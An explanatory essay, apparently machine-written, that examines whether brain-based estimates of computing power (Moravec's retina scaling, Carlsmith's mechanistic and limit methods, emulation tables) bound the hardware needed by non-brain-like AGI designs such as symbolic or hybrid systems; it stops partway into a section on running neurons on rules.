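# Do brain-based hardware estimates apply to AGI that is not built like a brain?

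## What brain-based hardware estimates are and what the dispute is about

A brain-based hardware estimate is a figure for the computing power or memory that would match the human brain. It is based on facts about nervous systems, such as how many neurons there are, how often they fire, or how the retina processes an image. Forecasters have used such estimates since at least the 1970s to judge when machines might match people. If matching a brain takes a certain number of operations per second, and computers get cheaper at a steady rate, forecasters can project the year when a machine that fast will become affordable. They can then use that year as a rough date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the full range of intellectual tasks a person can do.

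The roboticist Hans Moravec made the classic case that growth in computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive (*Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, 1998). He estimated the brain's computing power at about 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second) and complained that AI programs had spent three decades on machines of about 1 MIPS, which he rated as barely matching an insect.

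John McCarthy, who helped to found the field of AI and was Moravec's adviser, believed nearly the opposite. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that he thought the computers of thirty years earlier were already fast enough, if only people knew how to program them. He thought the field lacked ideas, and Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls him joking that the shortfall was two Newtons and three Einsteins. The computers available to AI researchers in the 1970s ran at about 1 MIPS, so if McCarthy had those machines in mind, he and Moravec differed by a factor of about 100 million.

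Disagreement about neuroscience alone doesn't explain a gap that wide. McCarthy thought that AI need not be limited to biological methods, and that the best organisation for a thinking program is very likely different from a person's. If he was right, engineers can learn little from a neuron count about how much hardware a differently organised program would need. He also thought that whenever a computer needs a great deal of computation to do a task as well as people, this proved that its designers did not understand the task.

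### Computing power and its units

Moravec counted instructions, which are the elementary steps of a program, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. 100 million MIPS is 10¹⁴, or a hundred trillion, instructions per second. Later authors usually count floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on numbers stored in a kind of scientific notation, and FLOP/s is the number of FLOP a computer does each second.

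MIPS and FLOP/s have no fixed conversion rate. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) compared them across several decades of computers and found that they rise together, but the ratio between them varies at least a hundredfold. A tenfold difference between an estimate in MIPS and one in FLOP/s therefore means very little.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) lists a graphics processor that cost roughly $10,000 and could reach up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion and could reach 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Allowing for the loose conversion, a university department could by then buy a single component that matched Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power.

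A computer needs enough memory and bandwidth as well as speed. Moravec paired his speed estimate with 100 million megabytes of memory. Carlsmith assumed sufficient memory and bandwidth, and warned that his figures therefore don't show which actual computers would be adequate. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) names memory capacity and the links between processors, ahead of processing power, as the main hardware bottlenecks in simulating mammalian brains.

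The distinction between running compute and training compute matters more for forecasting. Running compute is the number of operations per second that a finished system needs to perform. Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce the system by learning. The two can differ enormously. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, a program that sorts photographs into categories. It uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one image, but training it took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a billion times as much. At full speed, the $10,000 processor above could in principle classify ten thousand images a second, but it would need more than a day to do the training.

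Moravec's 100 million MIPS is the compute needed to run the system. He knew that learning would take more. He expected big computers at the factory, perhaps with 1,000 times the power of the machine inside a robot, to do the training once and then copy the results into every robot. But he compared only the compute for running with the price of computers.

Some programs use hardly any training compute. McCarthy describes MYCIN, a 1974 program that diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood. To make a program of that kind, an engineer interviews specialists and writes down what they know in a form the computer can apply. This labour takes the place of the training that ResNet-152 needs, and no estimate in FLOP will include it.

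### Four kinds of design

A machine's design, as distinct from its hardware, is how it represents knowledge and computes with it. Four kinds of design matter to the dispute, and they differ considerably in how they handle even a simple question, such as whether a penguin can fly.

Brain emulation is the approach closest to biology. Sandberg and Bostrom describe it as scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. If someone asks an emulated zoologist a yes-or-no question about penguins, the software updates the state of every simulated neuron, moment by moment, until the simulated speech areas produce a "no", the answer the original zoologist would have given. The builders need to know the brain's low-level structure and the rules by which each part affects its neighbours, but not where the fact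 about penguins is stored. The software must simulate the whole brain however easy the question is. No one has emulated a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report models that reproduce specific behaviours of a tiny worm, and feasibility studies near the scale of the human brain that rest on much simplified biology.

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and it learns the strengths of the connections from data. The units are loosely inspired by neurons, but the network does not copy an actual brain. After training on a large body of text, it turns the words of the penguin question into numbers, multiplies them by its connection strengths through layer after layer, and gives "no" as the most likely answer. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate how much this differs from emulation with the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may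 imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if it is asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. A true emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

Symbolic systems store explicit statements or rules and work by inference and search over them. In McCarthy's example, a program told about a bird infers by default that it can fly, then withdraws that conclusion on learning that the bird is a penguin. Ordinary logic does not allow this, because a new premise can add conclusions but never remove one, so logicians had to devise new methods of inference. The penguin inference takes only a few steps, but the computation grows when a program has to search through many possible inferences to find a useful one. That growth depends on the problem and the search method, not on anything about neurons.

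In a hybrid system, a neural network and a symbolic component each do part of the work. Given a photograph, the network might label the animal a penguin, and the symbolic component might then apply a rule about penguins to draw a conclusion. If the network were the size of ResNet-152, recognising the bird would take nearly all of the roughly ten billion operations. With an easy picture and a hard chain of inference, the reasoning could take most of the computation instead. Rathi (2022), in *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, favours designs that reproduce the main human cognitive processes one by one and combine them, partly on the ground that they need less computation than emulation does. Testing that claim would require measuring how much computation working hybrids use.

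### The headline figures

The best-known estimates span a huge range. The table gives Moravec's figures as he later reported them. The figures from inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil come from Sandberg and Bostrom's survey (1999) and from Rathi (2005). Sandberg and Bostrom's own calculations cover many levels of biological detail, and the table includes only the three that their workshop participants thought most plausible, according to AI Impacts (2015), which collects such estimates. All figures are for running compute.

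| Author | Year | Operations per second | What the figure is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | 10¹³ | Doing the job of the whole brain |
| Moravec | 1998 | 10¹⁴ | The same, after a change in how he scaled up from the retina |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | The brain's computational capacity |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | 10¹⁶ | Matching the function of every brain region |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | 10¹⁹ | Emulating the brain |
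| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | 10¹⁸, 10²² or 10²⁵ | Emulating the brain at three levels of detail |
| Carlsmith | 2020 | 10¹⁵ | More likely than not enough for the brain's tasks |
| Carlsmith | 2020 | 10²¹ | Less than a 10% chance that the tasks require more |

The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of a trillion, but much of the spread comes from authors answering different questions. Some estimate the computation needed to emulate the brain, which means reproducing its inner workings. That amount depends on how detailed the copy must be. Sandberg and Bostrom's full list runs from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons to 10⁴³ for one that follows single molecules. Others estimate what it takes to do the brain's tasks, which can leave out most of this detail. Kurzweil's two figures from 2005 differ a thousandfold because one is for emulation and the other is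 for the tasks. Central estimates for the tasks alone range from 10¹³ to about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which is still wide, but a forecaster could work with it if brain-based estimates apply to AGI at all.

### Three things "relevant" can mean

People who argue over whether these figures are relevant to AGI often have different claims in mind. One is that a computer of the estimated speed could run an AGI, given the right program. Another is that no AGI could run on a much slower computer. The forecasts rely on a third claim, that the figure predicts roughly when AGI will come.

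Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, uses an analogy to separate "enough" from "needed". Someone who wants to know whether they have enough bricks to build a bridge across a river studies the bridge already there and concludes that 100,000 would do. They now know that the minimum is no higher than 100,000, but not how much lower it might be. Carlsmith's estimates are all of this sort. He denies that any of his methods is a direct guide to the minimum, because the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's way. The 10²¹ in the table expresses more than 90% confidence that 10²¹ FLOP/s would be enough, not a claim that AGI needs that much.

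The claim about dates depends on a further premise, that working programs follow fairly soon after adequate hardware. Moravec had evidence for this. In the abstract of *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he wrote that the performance of AI machines improves at the same pace as researchers get faster computers. His favourite example was the 1990s, when the computing power available to researchers rose from 1 MIPS to more than 100 and machines began to read text, recognise speech and drive themselves across the country. Based on this record, he expected a $1,000 computer to have human-equivalent hardware by about 2030, and intelligence to arrive with it.

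Critics have also objected most strongly to this premise. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imagined debate with Moravec and others, Yudkowsky (2021) argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a given level of knowledge demands. Only the first is easy to chart, and not knowing either of the others is enough to make the forecast unreliable. He points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict AGI for the year in which engineers learned to supply a computer with 20 watts. This seems a fair objection to the claim about dates, but it doesn't refute the claim about sufficiency. The brain proves that some physical system can support general intelligence on 20 watts, though this doesn't indicate when anyone will build another.

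Later forecasters tried to fix the method by adding training compute. Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used brain-based figures as one input to an estimate of the compute needed to train an AGI, and her forecast centred on the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, credits her report with foreseeing the AI boom but finds those dates implausibly late today, with current discussion ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

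People have accepted some of these three claims while rejecting others. McCarthy would have granted that 100 million MIPS is enough, since he thought far less would do. He rejected the idea that it is needed, and he held that nobody can predict the date, because there is no schedule for discovering the missing ideas. Yudkowsky's position is similar, and he is even more confident that a skilled designer could build AGI with less computing power than the brain has. Moravec accepted both that the figure is enough and that the date can be predicted. His forecast required only that people who had hardware of about that size would find a program for it, not that the brain's figure be a strict minimum. This is why in 1974 he imagined a giant computer, growing year by year, on which to evolve the algorithms.

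One can even believe that an estimated amount of computing power is necessary for AGI but not sufficient. One speaker in Yudkowsky's dialogue wonders whether general intelligence might require simulating the brain down to its neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons. Yudkowsky finds the idea absurd, but anyone who held it would have to treat Moravec's 10¹⁴ as a very low minimum.

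## What each way of estimating assumes about the machine's design

Only some of the headline figures assume a machine that works like a brain. An estimate for brain emulation gives the hardware needed to copy neurons, so it applies directly only to a machine that copies them. Other estimates cover the hardware needed to reproduce just the signals that pass between neurons, or to run an ordinary program that does the same job as a piece of neural tissue. The less an estimate relies on neurons, the easier it is to apply to a symbolic or hybrid system, but it usually requires some other assumption instead, often one that is harder to check.

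### Emulation

For each of their emulation estimates, Sandberg and Bostrom calculated the running compute by multiplying the number of things the software tracks, the FLOP needed to update one of them once, and the number of times each is updated per second.

| Level of detail | Things to track | FLOP per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole populations of neurons | 10¹³ connections | 1 | 10² | 10¹⁵ |
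| Individual neurons that fire | 10¹⁵ connections | 10 | 10³ | 10¹⁸ |
| Voltages within each neuron | 10¹⁵ compartments | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²² |
| Amounts of small molecules in each part of a neuron | 10¹⁸ amounts | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁵ |
| Where protein complexes are and what state they are in | 10²¹ amounts | 10³ | 10⁶ | 10³⁰ |
| Single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 10³ | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ |

A compartment here is a short stretch of a neuron that the model treats as having a single voltage.

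The numbers are rough, and Carlsmith noticed that one seems inconsistent with the others. Updating 10¹⁵ connections a thousand times a second at 10 FLOP each takes 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but the published figure is 10¹⁸. A tenfold discrepancy matters little compared with the choice of row, since each row in the table requires at least a thousand times more computation than the one above it. From the price trend for ordinary computers, Sandberg and Bostrom expected $1 million to buy enough speed for the population model in 2023 and for the model of small molecules in 2087. So before estimating hardware needs, a forecaster who works from emulation has to decide how detailed the brain model must be, a question neuroscientists have not settled.

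The table covers only one design. No row gives the hardware needed to run a program that proves theorems by applying rules, which has no protein complexes to track.

Zanichelli and colleagues revisited these estimates in 2025. They call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" and quote the range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰, which leaves out the row for single molecules. To be more concrete, they worked through two scenarios. In the simpler one, each neuron is an "integrate-and-fire" unit that adds up the signals it receives, lets the total leak away over time, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. In the more complex one, each neuron has five compartments, and each compartment follows the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe how charged particles flow through a nerve cell's membrane. In this scenario, the synapses, or junctions between neurons, also grow briefly stronger or weaker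 with use.

In *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web summary of their report, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that a human-scale simulation would need about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and one to three million gigabytes of memory. Even an emulation could need more than this, because both scenarios leave out the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole groups of neurons, the possible contribution of non-neuronal cells, and the lasting changes in synapses that store memories. Without those changes, an emulation built to either scenario could not form new memories. It is hard to see how such a machine could count as AGI, since people learn much of what they need for a task while doing it. The figure also covers only the compute for running the emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues decline to estimate the compute needed to fit the model to data from a real brain, because it varies too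 much from case to case.

Even for a copy, the computing power needed depends partly on how programmers write the software, and could differ by a factor of ten or more between two teams that agree on every biological detail. Most simulations update every neuron and synapse at fixed intervals, typically ten thousand times a second, whether or not anything has happened there. Event-driven software updates a synapse only when a signal arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this cuts the total by a couple of orders of magnitude or more, because synapses account for most of the computation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a forum post drafted with the help of an AI model, puts the more complex scenario at 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, with 98% of it going to synapses. Its author estimates that event-driven methods and less precise arithmetic would reduce this to between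 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, even with an allowance for learning. By the author's own account, parts of that calculation are loosely checked, so the exact numbers deserve caution, but the post and the report agree that the reduction would be large.

### The mechanistic method

Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which models neurons but leaves out most of what goes on inside them. He reasons that a process inside a cell can affect how the brain performs a task only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that receives and sends the right signals can therefore ignore the rest of the cell's chemistry.

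The main signal is the spike, a brief electrical pulse that a neuron sends down its output fibre. When a spike reaches a synapse, it makes the neuron on the other side slightly more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith counts how many times per second spikes reach synapses across the brain, and multiplies that by the FLOP needed to represent each arrival.

The count depends on the number of synapses and how often each one receives a spike. The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. Firing rates are less certain. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and many earlier estimates used about that rate for the whole brain. Carlsmith thinks this is too high, mainly because spikes use energy. He cites a 2003 study by Peter Lennie, who estimated from the cortex's energy supply that its neurons fire about 0.16 times a second on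 average. Even with assumptions that understated the energy each spike uses, Lennie got only 0.94. Recordings from live animals often show higher rates, but electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1 spike a second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second.

For the cost of each event, his low figure is a single FLOP. If all a spike does is raise or lower the next neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, then one addition captures it. The addition need not even be very precise, because studies suggest that a synapse has only a few bits' worth of distinguishable strengths. His high figure is 100 FLOP. One researcher he cites, Rahul Sarpeshkar, budgets 40 FLOP to follow how the effect of a spike rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and Carlsmith adds a cushion for things he may have missed. Multiplying through:

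- low end: 10¹³ events per second × 1 FLOP = 10¹³ FLOP/s
- high end: 10¹⁵ events per second × 100 FLOP = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

A working model must also compute when each neuron fires. Carlsmith quotes figures of 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron for integrate-and-fire units and about a million for a single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley model. Across 100 billion neurons, these come to about 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, both roughly within his range. Researchers have also trained artificial neural networks to reproduce the behaviour of single cells in fine detail, and several of these need between 10⁷ and 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per cell. If every neuron in the brain needed a model like that, the total would be 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is above his range.

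Much of the gap between this range and the emulation figures arises because Carlsmith counts no computation for a synapse while no spike is arriving. Updating every synapse a thousand times a second would require 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, before multiplying by the number of FLOP per update. He regards the wasted updates as an engineering problem rather than something the brain's tasks require, and the computation saved by event-driven software suggests he is right.

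This range is the main basis for Carlsmith's judgement that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough. He found the reasons for going lower stronger than the reasons for going higher, and various experts found estimates of this size plausible. He is frank about the weaknesses of this judgement. He is a philosopher by training, and he suspects that the more than thirty experts he consulted leaned towards low figures because of how he came to talk to them. The experts also began from different defaults, and present data can't settle which is right. Some took a simple model that had worked and asked what evidence there was for adding to it, while others took the full complexity of the cell and asked what evidence there was for leaving anything out.

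Neuroscientists can hardly be confident about which details of a neuron can safely be left out of a model. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated computer chip, in which they could observe and alter everything. They found interesting patterns but could not recover how the chip processes information, which was already on record.

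Similar numbers from many other people add little support, because they rely on the same approach and would all be wrong if it were. Carlsmith reviews a long list of estimates, from 1989 onwards, that multiply synapses by firing rates in the same way, and finds that they differ mostly in the values they use.

Rosa Cao, a philosopher of neuroscience at Stanford, raises a more basic objection in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Rosa Cao, August 7, 2019* (2019). She doubts that there is a single correct description of the computation a brain performs. Many models could reproduce some of the brain's behaviour to within some margin of error, and nobody can say which details matter without first specifying which behaviour they want to reproduce. She also points out that a computer needs a lot of computation to simulate protein interactions that simply happen in a cell. The computation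 needed to simulate neurons may therefore reflect how inefficiently digital computers imitate chemistry more than how hard the brain's tasks are. Cao thinks that a model containing only the processes that matter for a set of tasks might need quite little computation, but she finds it hard to have firm intuitions about this without a method for identifying those processes.

Carlsmith partly agrees. He extends his bridge analogy to an old bridge made of steel, and asks how many bricks would be "equivalent" to it. One can build a bridge out of bricks, but the question has no answer until someone explains what they want to know. For the same reason, he claims only that a certain kind of model, in which simulated neurons pass spikes through simulated synapses, would probably do the brain's tasks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. He doesn't claim that this figure is the brain's equivalent in FLOP/s.

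This condition is easy to lose when other people borrow the number. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) keeps it, describing 10¹⁵ as the amount needed to replicate the brain's competence in a brain-like way. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, assumes that the tasks hardest to automate need about as much computation as a human brain. It converts 10¹⁵ FLOP/s into about 3 × 10²² FLOP a year, raises the figure to 10²⁴ on the ground that the brain is highly efficient, and treats the result as the minimum computation needed to run an AI on those tasks. Nothing in Carlsmith's work supports using the number as a minimum for any program, because his estimate is of an amount that is probably enough for a brain-like one. *GATE* does call the parameter highly uncertain and allows a factor of 100 either way. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) is more careful. It uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s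 as a convenient unit for measuring computing power on the scale of civilisations, and denies that a computer would reproduce a human mind just by reaching that speed.

### The functional method

Another way, which Carlsmith calls the functional method, is to find a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do, see how much computation the machine uses, and scale up. The best-known example is in Moravec's *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998), which scales up from the retina to estimate 100 million MIPS for the whole brain.

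The retina, a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does the first stage of visual processing. It has about 100 million neurons, but only about a million fibres carry its output to the rest of the brain. Each fibre covers one small patch of the image and signals whether the light there differs from the light next to it or has just changed. In robot vision, these tasks are called edge detection and motion detection. Moravec judged that the retina handles about ten complete images a second.

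He knew from robotics what the same work costs a computer. A typical vision program took about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement in a comparable video image. The rest is multiplication:

- 1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions = 100 million instructions per image
- 100 million instructions × 10 images per second = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS
- 1,000 MIPS × 100,000, because he took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina = 100 million MIPS

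The last figure is 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

For anyone who doubts that AGI will resemble a brain, the most important number here is the 100 instructions, which come from ordinary robot-vision code. Moravec asked only what the retina produces and how many instructions a program would need to produce the same thing. He did not count the retina's synapses, ask how often its cells fire, or assume that the program was a neural network. If the best vision program had been a neural network, he could have used its instruction count just as well.

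Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second assumes efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons achieve together. Spread over 100 billion neurons, it allows each one 1,000 instructions per second, and a real neuron can produce up to 1,000 finely timed spikes in that time. Moravec said that this was probably too little to simulate an actual neuron, but he never meant the estimate to cover a brain simulation, so it is a mistake to object that it is too small for one.

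Other people have used the method on different parts of the brain. Carlsmith lists two estimates by Kurzweil: 10¹⁴ calculations per second, based on a program that locates sounds, and 10¹⁵, based on a simulation of part of the cerebellum, which helps control movement. In 2019, the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler compared the brain with neural networks that classify images, transcribe speech and translate text, and concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough. These estimates are based on quite different programs, so it is mildly reassuring that they fall within a factor of about ten of one another.

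The functional method's comparisons mostly concern perception, movement and language, where people have programs to compare with known brain functions. None of them estimates the computation needed to plan a research project or check a long proof, which is the kind of work symbolic systems are supposed to do best. When Moravec scaled up from the retina to the whole brain, he assumed in effect that a program would need as much computation to do the work of a cubic centimetre of tissue involved in reasoning as to do the work of a cubic centimetre of retina. That might be true, but the retina gives no evidence for it. So although the functional method makes no assumption about the design of the program that replaces the retina, it makes a large one about how much computation is needed to replace the rest of the brain.

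### Can the retina stand for the whole brain?

Ten years before his report with Bostrom, Sandberg questioned this scaling step in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), which also includes Moravec's replies. Sandberg objected that the retina is unusual tissue because it is highly optimised, has a repeating structure and must be flat to work. The cortex is a dense three-dimensional network, and he thought it could have significantly more computing power.

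Sandberg also thought that Moravec was mistaken to scale up by volume and should have compared numbers of neurons, because the retina and the brain have such different structures. The retina has 10⁸ neurons and Sandberg put the brain at 10¹¹ to 10¹², which makes the brain equal to 1,000 to 10,000 retinas instead of 100,000. He concluded that Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS might be 10 to 100 times too small.

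This correction is the right size but goes in the wrong direction. At 1,000 MIPS per retina, 1,000 to 10,000 retinas come to 1 million to 10 million MIPS, 10 to 100 times less than Moravec's figure. Counting neurons therefore makes his estimate look too high. The usual modern count of about 86 billion neurons gives slightly under 1 million MIPS (10¹² instructions per second). Moravec doesn't mention the error in his reply.

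Sandberg had a separate reason for a higher number. The cortex seems to be organised into small columns of about 100 neurons, and he treated each column as a single unit of thought. That gives about 10⁸ columns. If each connects to 1% of the others, there are 10¹⁴ links between columns, and at 100 spikes a second these carry 10¹⁶ signals per second. At one instruction per signal, he got 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. This is the mechanistic method with columns in place of neurons, so it can't be used to correct an estimate that avoided assuming the machine works like a cortex.

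In his reply, Moravec defended scaling by volume. He argued that evolution can fill a given space with two small neurons or one twice as large, and that either takes about the same materials and energy. One neuron with thousands of synapses might do the work of dozens that have only a few each, so he expected evolution to get as much useful computation as it could from each cubic centimetre rather than each cell. The argument is reasonable, but nobody in the exchange offers a measurement to support it. Moravec also admitted that his estimate could be too high, because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin that evolution may have packed more computation into it than into ordinary brain tissue. It could also be too low if the rest of the brain, which doesn't need to let light through, evolved better arrangements.

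He rejected Sandberg's count of signals on principle. The number of times that components switch on and off is a poor measure of computation, Moravec wrote, because the constraints on a system's structure can make a huge difference to how much switching a given result takes. What matters is the result, "not the fuss in doing it." The same complaint applies to Carlsmith's count of spikes, and indeed to any estimate that starts from what neurons do instead of from what they accomplish. Someone who presses ten times as many keys has not necessarily written ten times as much.­

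Moravec also wrote that more specialised forms of control and learning seemed much better for robots than neural networks. A robot with a fast processor doesn't have to rely on huge numbers of very slow components, as the brain does. He clearly did not regard his hardware estimate as the requirement for a brain-like machine.

Carlsmith examined functional estimates in detail and gave them less weight than mechanistic ones, for three reasons. He was unsure how much computation it takes to reproduce everything the chosen part of the brain does. For estimates based on the visual cortex, which processes images after the retina does, he was also unsure what the tissue is doing. And like Sandberg, he worried that the retina differs too much from the rest of the brain.

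Moravec allows each output fibre of the retina 100 instructions ten times a second, or 1,000 instructions per second. The neural networks that need 10⁷ to 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per cell include two trained to predict the spikes of retinal output cells, so those two need at least ten thousand times as much computation. But far simpler models can also predict well. Carlsmith cites a 2016 talk by the neuroscientist Markus Meister about one whose predictions had an 80% correlation with the responses of real cells to a naturalistic film. The cells' own responses to repeated showings correlate at only 85 to 90%, so a model that used more computation could not have done much better. Carlsmith treats the compute-heavy networks as even weaker evidence than the rest. A robot that only has to find edges does not need such a network, although matching a cell spike for spike may require one.

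This also makes the two methods hard to rank. Someone using the mechanistic method can count synapses in the whole brain but doesn't know how much of their activity matters. With the functional method, we know exactly what a program has achieved, but only for a small and perhaps unrepresentative part of the brain. For a machine that is not built like a brain, Moravec is closer to asking the right question, even though Carlsmith has better evidence for his answer.

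### Estimates that ignore how neurons work

AI Impacts estimated the brain's computing power without modeling how neurons work. It started from how much traffic the brain's connections carry, then used the ratio of traffic to arithmetic in a few existing computers to get 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This assumes the brain has the same balance between communication and computation as those computers, a strong assumption about an organ that evolved under quite different pressures. Carlsmith did not vet the estimate and mentions it mainly to prompt further work.

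He is more interested in a ceiling based on energy, which he calls the limit method. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain uses about 20 joules a second, so it can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second, however its neurons work. Carlsmith cites a 2016 calculation by Sandberg that uses a somewhat smaller minimum and gives 1.6 × 10²². The true number is probably far lower, because synapses and cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times more energy than the physical minimum, according to a 1998 estimate that Carlsmith also cites.

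This gives a limit on FLOP/s only if we assume that a computer could do the brain's tasks without using many more FLOP than the brain erases bits. Cao's point about free chemistry challenges that assumption. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing information, but a chemical process might erase very little and still take many operations to simulate. If the brain relies on such processes and no shortcut exists, a computer could need more FLOP than the energy limit suggests. Carlsmith accepts that the method is not conclusive. He still thinks a requirement above 10²¹ FLOP/s is unlikely, because some of the experts he spoke to were quite confident in arguments of this kind and his other methods give lower estimates.

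## Whether hardware that matches the brain is enough for any design

Suppose one of these estimates is right, and a computer running at N FLOP/s could do everything the brain does. The usual argument for treating the brain as an upper bound shows, at most, that some kind of AGI could run on that computer. It leaves open whether the computer could run every other kind, including one that works by rules and logic.

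### The argument from existence

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The human brain is generally intelligent.
2. Some program could do what the brain does, producing equally good outputs from the same inputs.
3. A computer needs no more than N FLOP/s to run that program at human speed.
4. So some program reaches human level on N FLOP/s.

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes writes in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that everyone agrees the brain's computation is an upper bound for AGI. Most people in the debate do agree, but each premise behind this view needs careful examination.

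People are intelligent even though no single brain can do everything that people can do, so Carlsmith words his claim task by task. If F FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, then for any task a human brain can perform, F FLOP/s is enough to perform that task. He doesn't require one machine that matches the best physicist and the best violinist at once. An AGI could cover the full range the way a person does, by learning each job as it comes up.

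Carlsmith assumes that a program could do what the brain does. He notes that some people dispute this and doesn't defend it. The assumption concerns only inputs and outputs, so someone who thinks that no machine could be conscious can still accept it. One of his example tasks is reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour. The time limit matters because FLOP/s is a rate. A computer a hundredth as fast could run the same program, but it would need more than four days.

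The premise about speed is no more certain than the value of N, and Carlsmith is much more confident that 10²¹ FLOP/s is enough than that 10¹⁵ is. An experiment that Byrnes describes in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* is one reason to be cautious about low values. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to design a circuit of just 37 logic gates that performed a function that seemed impossible with those parts. The circuit exploited stray electrical effects between its components, and it ran differently on nominally identical chips. Byrnes suspects that evolution sometimes uses neurons in similarly odd ways. If the brain's abilities depend much on such effects, a model that only passes spikes between neurons might be unable to do the brain's tasks, and N would have to be higher.

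### A bound on the best design

Write C*(A) for the least running compute with which any program of design A reaches human level. If no program of that design ever gets there, C*(A) is infinite. The conclusion of the argument is then:

the smallest C*(A), over all designs A, ≤ N

When N comes from counting spikes and synapses, the program in the premises is a network of simulated neurons, so we also learn that C*(simulated neurons) ≤ N. But if N is 10¹⁵, C*(symbolic) could be 10¹², 10²⁰ or infinite without making any of the three premises false.

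Journeys work the same way. A vehicle can get from London to New York in about eight hours if it is a plane, but a ship takes about a week and a train can't make the trip.

Moravec's use of robot-vision code doesn't show that hardware matching the brain is enough for any design. Nobody has programs that do the work of the rest of the brain, so nobody can say what design they would have.

A real design could easily end up above N. Byrnes expects AGI to run on modest hardware, but he lists the ways he might be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more. He thinks the most likely is that researchers will miss some principle that the brain uses, one that isn't strictly necessary but cuts the computation by many orders of magnitude, and will make up for it with brute force. A symbolic system might have this problem if it had to search through millions of possible inferences where a person sees almost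 at once which one is relevant.

Byrnes also describes two schools of thought about how efficient machines will be compared with the brain. One expects AGI to become far more efficient, because evolution hardly selected for writing computer code or inventing technology. The other expects machines to remain much less efficient for a long time, because evolution has filled the brain with finely tuned machinery that programmers will struggle to reproduce. Byrnes mostly rejects the second view because he thinks a small team could work out whatever tuning matters by trial and error. But both schools can accept the brain as an upper bound on the hardware AGI needs, because the bound requires only that a suitable program exists, and they disagree about which programs people will find.

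Carlsmith also distinguishes the FLOP/s required to do the brain's tasks by any means from the FLOP/s required by a system that engineers could find and train. The argument from existence limits only the first, because people might never write the best program that runs on N FLOP/s.

A design can also require few FLOP/s and still be impossible to build. A machine that stored a reply to every possible message and looked up the right one would do hardly any arithmetic. But there are about 10¹⁴³ different messages of 100 characters, even using only letters and spaces, and the observable universe has only around 10⁸⁰ atoms to store the replies in. Carlsmith rules out such cases by assuming that memory is adequate but not absurdly plentiful, and C*(A) needs the same restriction.

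### Running neurons on rules

We can get an upper bound on the hardware that some symbolic systems need. If a symbolic language can express any program, it can express a simulation of neurons, and that simulation would be as intelligent as the same simulation written in any other language.

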